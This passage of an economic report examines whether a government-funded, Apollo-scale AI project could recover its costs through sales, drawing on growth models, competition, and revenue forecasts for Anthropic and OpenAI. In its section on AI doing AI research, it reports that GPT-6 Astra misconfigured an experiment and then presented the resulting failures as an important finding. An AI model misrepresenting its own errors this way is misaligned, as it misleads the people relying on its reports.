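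Even with such bottlenecks, Potlogea and Ho report that growth in the simulations may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Simulated investment in AI is $25 trillion in 2025, about a hundred times the annual budget of the Apollo-sized project. When Potlogea and Ho allowed for research benefits that investors don't capture and for uncertainty about how far automation can go, investment dropped from 24% of world output to 15%.

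Potlogea and Ho do not believe all of this, and they consider the model's prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a plainer introduction, advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions. The model assumes that AI can eventually replace people at every task, given enough compute, and that it needs no robots to do physical work. But the model also leaves out advances in other technologies, which lowers its growth estimates.

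A more serious limitation for a self-funding project is that GATE has no companies competing for customers. A single planner decides how much the world invests and counts every benefit to consumers as a return, whereas a seller receives only what customers pay it. Potlogea and Ho mention that AI companies may capture only a small part of the benefits. If GATE is even roughly right about those benefits, a legislature has a good reason to fund AI development from taxes, but the model does not show that sales could repay the money.

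The formula gives a reason to expect the seller's share to shrink. Suppose AI increased the supply of half of all tasks tenfold, the supply of the others stayed the same, and competition set the price of each task. With ρ at −0.65, spending on the automated tasks would fall from half of all spending on labour to 18%. If AI increased their supply a hundredfold, it would fall to 5%, with the rest going to tasks AI could not yet do. Total spending would grow with the economy, but in this example not enough to offset the smaller share.

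### How quickly organisations would buy

Customers may also be slow to start paying for work that AI can already do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast that transformation happens. In their main example, medicine, AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks.

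A pharmaceutical company in that position might buy plenty of model access for its chemists. But it could not earn anything from most of the new drugs until the trials ended, which would limit what it was willing to spend on access. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), two of the same researchers had argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

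Sales so far are hard to reconcile with a very slow version of this view. Anthropic earned 14 times as much in the first half of 2026 as it had a year earlier, which means many organisations changed their spending within months. But a company can buy a tool for its programmers without changing much else. Much of the Apollo-sized project's income would have to come from work that organisations cannot hand over so easily. Better models would help with some obstacles, such as the need to check everything, but would not remove professional licensing rules or a hospital's liability for mistakes.

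### The lead over the next seller

The third premise seems the weakest. Even if AI did trillions of dollars' worth of work and customers were eager to buy it, competition could leave most of the benefit with them. A customer will not pay more for the best model than

price of the next-best model + extra value of the best one.

Suppose a client gets $600 of value from each successful project and nothing from a failure, and a competitor charges $30 per attempt. The most that the leading seller can charge then depends on how often each model succeeds:

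| Leader succeeds | Competitor succeeds | Most the leader can charge per attempt |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 41% | 21% | $150 |
| 41% | 40% | $36 |
| 80% | 79% | $36 |
| 80% | 40% | $270 |

When the leading developer's model and its rival's both improve from succeeding on about 40% of projects to about 80%, clients get twice as many successful projects, but the leader can't charge more than before. It earns more only if its lead grows or clients buy more. A state project could therefore have a model far better than any sold today and still fail to cover its costs.

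The first row is close to current results on the Remote Labor Index. In Anthropic's comparison, its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. The sellers' models score much closer together on other professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests models on 122 long tasks from 55 industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 45.9%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with 43.4% each, and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. Only four tasks separated first place from fourth.

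Leads also tend to be short. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of ability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In cybersecurity, the best downloadable model was about as good as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. Downloadable models can also be much cheaper, as DeepSeek's prices show.

A seller's cheaper models can also compete with its most expensive one. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it scored 61 on an independent index of ability, one point more than Fable 5, and cost $2.03 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5, according to the newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. Anthropic has since lowered Fable's price to $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2.

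Competition hasn't yet taken away the leading sellers' margins. Anthropic's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, despite several strong competitors. Sevilla and colleagues point out that profits are often high when there are few sellers, and that companies can specialise, as Anthropic has done with programming. They also think models might become harder to replace if they learned continually from each customer's work, because a new model would have to learn it all again.

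A state project's position in the market therefore matters at least as much as its models' ability. A project that merged the leading laboratories would start with a larger lead over the next seller. One that began separately and reached the frontier at the same time as three competitors would probably have to match their prices.

### AI that does AI research

The project would need to sell less if AI could do much of its research. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, OpenAI would have saved about 31% of its development cost if AI had replaced all of its researchers at no cost. Most of the rest was compute, which automated researchers would also need for their experiments.

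The automated researchers themselves might be fairly cheap. At Fable 5.2's average of $26.54 per test task, 100,000 tasks a day would cost just under $1 billion a year, about 5% of what Anthropic was spending on development in early 2026. But some research tasks take far longer than the test tasks, and a badly planned experiment can waste much more than the agent costs. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

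Kapoor and colleagues have also tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research on their own. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked results, where it has improved rapidly. So AI may make programming and routine experiments much cheaper well before it can decide which experiments are worth doing.

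Even very capable automated researchers might not reduce total spending. They would make it cheaper to build a model as good as today's, but this would mainly help a project that was behind. A project at the frontier would have to stay ahead of competitors with similar tools, so it would probably spend the savings on more experiments. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, so in that case AI led to additional work rather than savings on planned work. OpenAI's plans for much higher training costs also suggest that spending will rise.

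Faster research would also shorten the time each model has to earn back its cost. GPT-5 recovered about 40% of its development cost in its four months as OpenAI's leading model. If automated research had halved both GPT-5's development cost and its time as the leading model, it would still have recovered only about 40%.

The project would benefit much more if it alone had the automated researchers, because its costs would fall while its competitors took as long as before to catch up. But if it sold its best model, competitors could use that model for their own research. Customers pay for a lead over the next-best seller, so the project could sell an older model that was still ahead of the competition and keep the newest. If the newest was only slightly better than what competitors offered, though, the project would have to choose between selling it and protecting its lead.

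## How soon income could catch up with cost

AI companies have mostly sold more than they forecast, but they have pushed back the dates when they expect to cover all their costs. A government planning a state project would have to rely on similar forecasts.

### What the companies forecast

In 2025 Anthropic expected to break even in 2028, as Smith (2025) reports in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, about two years early, but made a loss again in the third.

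Forecasts of Anthropic's free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on equipment and buildings, moved in the opposite direction. Except for the last row, the table's figures are Anthropic's own forecasts, reported in TipRanks' *Anthropic Raises Its 2028 Revenue and Cash Flow Guidance to Staggering Amounts*, The Information and The Express Tribune's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). The last row is a Goldman Sachs forecast from 凤凰网's *高盛预计Anthropic 2030年营收超6000亿美元，五年增长逾130倍* (2026).

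| Forecast | Revenue in 2026, $ billion | In 2027 | In 2028 | Cash flow turns positive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | 15.2 | 38.9 | | 2027 |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | up to 18 | 55 | | 2028 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | | | 190–200 | |
| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | 52 | 136 | | 2030 |

If Goldman is right about 2026, Anthropic's sales that year will be more than three times what the company expected a year earlier. But the expected date for positive cash flow has moved back three years, because expected spending on training and running models also grew. Goldman helped lead Anthropic's share sale, so it had a reason to be optimistic about revenue. *高盛为Anthropic IPO强力背书* (鲍, 2026) reports that Goldman gave investors the figures orally and did not publish them in a written report.

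OpenAI also raised its forecasts of revenue and cash burn. In 2025 it expected revenue of about $200 billion in 2030, and it expected to burn $115 billion through 2029. By July 2026 it expected revenue of $350 billion in 2030, and it expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. These figures come from a presentation obtained by the Financial Times and summarised in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026). OpenAI planned to take in about $840 billion over those five years and spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure alone.

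The July total was an improvement on the $305 billion OpenAI had forecast in May, but it may already be out of date. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

Costs are hard to predict even a few months ahead. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis's *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a profit of more than $1 billion for the quarter that had just begun. The expected profit margin was about 6%, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*, which implies revenue of about $17 billion. Revenue was almost exactly that, but costs were higher than forecast and Anthropic made a loss.

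Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much longer-range forecast in *Situational Awareness* in 2024. He thought it plausible that a single big technology company would be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. He was extending OpenAI's growth at the time, which was doubling its revenue about every six months. Anthropic, which had overtaken OpenAI by mid-2026, expected to reach a rate of only $50 billion a year by the end of June. The two companies' combined rate passed $100 billion by August, and Anthropic may reach that alone in early 2027. An error of a factor of two is fairly good for a two-year forecast in such a fast-growing industry.

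Other forecasts were too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, looked back at predictions made in December 2024 for 2025 and found them "much too bearish about AI revenue".

### A formula for the crossover

Suppose a project now has sales of R a year at a gross margin of m. Its other costs, including development and new data centres, are C a year. If sales grow by a factor of g each year and the other costs by a factor of h, the project covers its costs after t years, when

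m × R × gᵗ = C × hᵗ.

Solving for t gives

t = ln(C ÷ mR) ÷ ln(g ÷ h),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For the Apollo-sized project, C is $244 billion. Suppose the project takes over Anthropic's business, so that R is $68 billion (four times its sales in the third quarter of 2026), and m is 50%. It then has $34 billion a year to pay costs about seven times as large. If sales triple every year and the budget stays fixed, income catches up after 1.8 years. If the budget doubles every year, income catches up after 4.9 years. If the budget grows as fast as sales, income never catches up.

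The last column shows how much money the project would need from elsewhere before the crossover.

| Sales each year | Budget each year | Years at a 30% margin | At 50% | At 85% | Shortfall until then at 50%, $ billion |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| × 3 | fixed | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 250 |
| × 2 | fixed | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 390 |
| × 1.5 | fixed | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 670 |
| × 3 | × 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 630 |
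| × 3 | × 2 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3,450 |
| × 2 | × 2 | never | never | never | no limit |

Sales growth affects how soon income catches up with cost more than the margin does. With a fixed budget and sales that triple each year, raising the margin from 50% to 85% brings the break-even date forward by six months. If sales only double each year, that date is a year later than if they triple.

Two rows of the table show a project breaking even after 4.9 years, but at very different levels of sales. If sales grow by half each year and the budget stays fixed, the project breaks even with sales of $488 billion a year. If sales triple and the budget doubles each year, it breaks even with sales of $14 trillion a year, almost as much as all American employees earn. Sales could not keep tripling for that long, so in practice a project whose budget doubled every year would probably never break even.

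Revenue growth is very uncertain even over a few months. FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026) projects that Anthropic's annualised revenue will reach $128 billion by May 2027, with an 80% chance of it being between $92 billion and $188 billion. Rising from $80 billion in October to $128 billion in May would mean that sales multiply by 2.2 a year. At that rate, a project with a fixed budget and a 50% margin would break even in early 2029. The low figure would put the date in 2034, and the high figure in early 2028.

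By the same formula, if the $5 billion follower took over a business like DeepSeek's, with annualised revenue of $1 billion, and had a 50% margin, it would break even in 2.1 years with sales tripling every year and a fixed budget. If it had to double its budget every year to stay a few months behind the frontier, it would need 5.7 years.

### What the dates assume

The earliest dates are based on the government taking over a leading seller and paying nothing for it. Dina reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion on the stock market in early December. At that price, the purchase would cost more than five times the $250 billion shortfall in the first row.

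Losing some customers in the takeover would matter much less. If half of Anthropic's foreign customers left, sales would fall by about a sixth, and income would catch up with cost only two months later if the remaining sales tripled every year. The delay would be longer if the takeover also slowed growth.

Anthropic's growth is already slowing. Its sales rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, a pace that would multiply them by 4.7 over a year. But according to Sacra, its annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, which would multiply it by only 2.3 over a year. FutureSearch reports that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers whom Anthropic is now cutting off for breaking its usage policy.

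Goldman expects revenue to grow 2.6 times in 2027, about 1.8 times a year in 2028 and 2029, and 1.55 times in 2030. On this path, Anthropic's annual sales would first exceed $488 billion in 2030. If sales tripled every year, they would reach an annualized rate of $488 billion by mid-2028.

The project would also need enough chips and power to serve its customers. At a 50% margin and the rental example's $12 billion a year per gigawatt, serving them would take about 20 gigawatts, on top of the 13 to 19 gigawatts the project would buy with its first three years of development money. At an 85% margin, it would take less than 4 gigawatts. Anthropic says a lack of compute has already limited its business, so a state project that could not get enough chips would probably grow more slowly than the formula assumes.

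A project can also break even and then return to losses. Despite Anthropic's profitable quarter in 2026, Goldman expects the company's operating loss to grow to $40.4 billion in 2027 before it returns to profit in 2029. A legislature that stopped funding a state project after its first profitable quarter might have to resume funding it within a year.

### Starting without customers

A new project would start with no sales, so it would need years to reach the level that a takeover of an existing company would provide immediately.

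Anthropic had its first significant sales in 2023. PitchBook puts its annualised revenue at $1 billion in late 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025. It reached $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about three and a half years after the company began selling. OpenAI's revenue grew more slowly. Sacra's *OpenAI* reports that the company began selling access to developers in 2020 and had annualised revenue of $200 million in 2022 and $40 billion in July 2026.

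Other well-funded developers have earned much less. In June 2026 PitchBook estimated xAI's annualised revenue at $3.2 billion, although the company had some of the world's largest data centres. Safe Superintelligence, valued at $32 billion, had no revenue.

The table estimates how long a new state project's income would take to catch up with its cost. The faster column follows Anthropic's sales up to $68 billion. The slower one assumes that sales take three years to reach $1 billion, roughly as OpenAI's did, and then triple every year. Both columns allow a year to train a first model and assume a fixed budget and a 50% margin.

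| Stage | Faster, years | Slower, years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Train a first model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| From first sales to $1 billion a year | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| From $1 billion to $68 billion | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| From $68 billion to $488 billion | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 6.3 | 9.6 |

Starting without customers therefore adds between four and a half and eight years. A project that began in January 2027 would break even between 2033 and 2036. If it spent $244 billion every year from the start, it would need between $1.3 trillion and $2.1 trillion before breaking even. Buying Anthropic at its December value and covering the $250 billion shortfall would cost about $1.65 trillion, which is within that range, so a takeover would break even years sooner but might not cost less.

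A new project could spend less while it had few customers, but it would then take longer to produce a model good enough to attract them. The faster column may also be too optimistic, because Anthropic entered the market when there were few competitors. However, many more organisations now know how to use AI, and a government could order its own ministries to become customers.

### How a race raises costs

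Competition links growth in sales and costs, which the formula treats as separate. When a developer's sales rise, it can afford a larger training run, and its rivals then have to spend more or fall behind.

Suppose two developers each have $50 billion left after serving customers and spend $60 billion on development. The next year, sales triple, and each has $150 billion left after serving customers. If both still spent $60 billion on development, each would have a surplus of $90 billion. But if one spends the whole $150 billion on better models, the other may lose its customers unless it does the same, and then neither has a surplus.

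Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has defended its spending in similar terms. In November 2025 he wrote that having too little computing power was a greater and more likely risk for the company than having too much, as Smith reports. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the same month that it could break even if it wanted to. Based on the 2025 accounts, OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion even if it had spent nothing on development, so to break even it would also have had to cut marketing or administration.

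Competition can also reduce income. OpenAI has cut its prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic and to compete with cheaper downloadable models. If competition lowered the project's margin from 50% to 40% and its yearly sales growth from a factor of 3 to 2.5, and its budget also had to grow by half each year, income would catch up with cost after 4.3 years instead of 1.8.

A government might be able to slow the race by merging its domestic laboratories or agreeing with other countries to limit training. But if it announced a project the size of Apollo, foreign competitors would probably spend more, and so might any American company left out of the project.

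### The early case

In July 2026, SemiAnalysis made one of the most optimistic forecasts, that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $300 billion by the end of 2027. At an 85% margin, that would leave $255 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, enough to pay for the Apollo-sized project about a year from now.

To get there, Anthropic would have to add about $15 billion of annualised revenue every month, roughly three times the pace of about $5 billion a month between the end of July and October, though it added much more in October than in either of the previous two months.

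Jim Schneider, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, expects AI companies' margins to improve because computing is becoming cheaper while usage grows. He forecasts that monthly token use by people and companies will rise 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or about 2.2-fold each year.

Revenue would grow that fast only if the average price per token stayed the same. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in March 2023, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $10 in October 2026, according to Sacra. That is a fall of almost 40% a year. If average prices fell at that rate, revenue would grow only 1.3 times a year, and the project would need nearly seven years to break even on a fixed budget. Average prices have probably fallen more slowly, because GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model when it came out and Sol is one of its cheaper ones.

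### The late case

Most published forecasts point to about 2030 or later. Goldman's is the most detailed:

| Anthropic, $ billion | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 136 | 442 | 685 |
| Operating result | −40.4 | positive | +65.2 |
| Free cash flow | −65.7 | negative | +33.6 |

On these figures, Anthropic would pass the second test, covering current development, in 2029, and the third, which adds the capital for the next generation, in 2030. Even then, it would keep only about $5 of every $100 in sales. Goldman expects it to be spending nearly $400 billion a year on computing by 2030, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue by 2030*.

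Other revenue forecasts are much lower. The next table shows what each would leave for a project with a $244 billion budget. The last three rows are PitchBook scenarios from before Anthropic published its accounts.

| Forecast | Sales, $ billion | Left at a 50% margin | Left at 85% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's own, 2028 | 190–200 | 95–100 | 162–170 |
| OpenAI's own, 2030 | 350 | 175 | 298 |
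| Anthropic, pessimistic, 2030 | 150–200 | 75–100 | 128–170 |
| Anthropic, middle, 2030 | 250–350 | 125–175 | 213–298 |
| Anthropic, optimistic, 2030 | 400–500 | 200–250 | 340–425 |

At a 50% margin, only the top of PitchBook's optimistic range covers the budget. At an 85% margin, the middle range might also cover it and OpenAI's forecast would, but OpenAI's actual margin has been less than half that.

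The late case fits the evidence better than the early one, because sales growth is slowing and both companies plan to buy much more compute. But it still requires the project's budget to stay at $244 billion until 2030, and a leading company might be spending much more than that on development by then.

### The case for never

Few prominent sceptics argue that AI companies can never cover their costs. Stanciuc reports that the research firm New Constructs called Anthropic's share sale the "most ridiculous IPO of 2026" and valued the company at as little as $144 billion. That is about a tenth of its market price, but a company that could never make money would be worth much less. Zitron comes closer to arguing that they can never cover their costs, claiming that AI companies lose money on every customer, but their gross margins contradict this.

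A better argument that income would never catch up with cost is that development costs could grow as fast as revenue. Sevilla and colleagues give this as a reason some investors might doubt that fast growth will bring large profits. They themselves think profitability is "very possible", partly because business customers are less likely to leave and models may stay competitive for longer than GPT-5 did.

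OpenAI's newest forecast gives some evidence against the argument. The company expects $35 billion of revenue and a cash burn of $45 billion in 2026, implying spending of about $80 billion. In 2027 it expects $105 billion of revenue and a burn of $40 billion, implying spending of about $145 billion. Revenue would triple while spending grew by 81%. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI would take in more cash than it spent in 2028.

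But OpenAI does not expect sales to keep tripling. Sales would need to grow by about half each year to get from $105 billion in 2027 to its July forecast of $350 billion in 2030. To break even that year, OpenAI would then have to slow its spending growth to 34% a year or less while its competitors were still trying to overtake it.

If a private developer could not slow down, its investors would eventually stop paying, and it would have to cut research or close. A state project could keep losing money for longer because the legislature can raise taxes. The project would therefore be more likely than a company to stay at the frontier without ever covering its costs.
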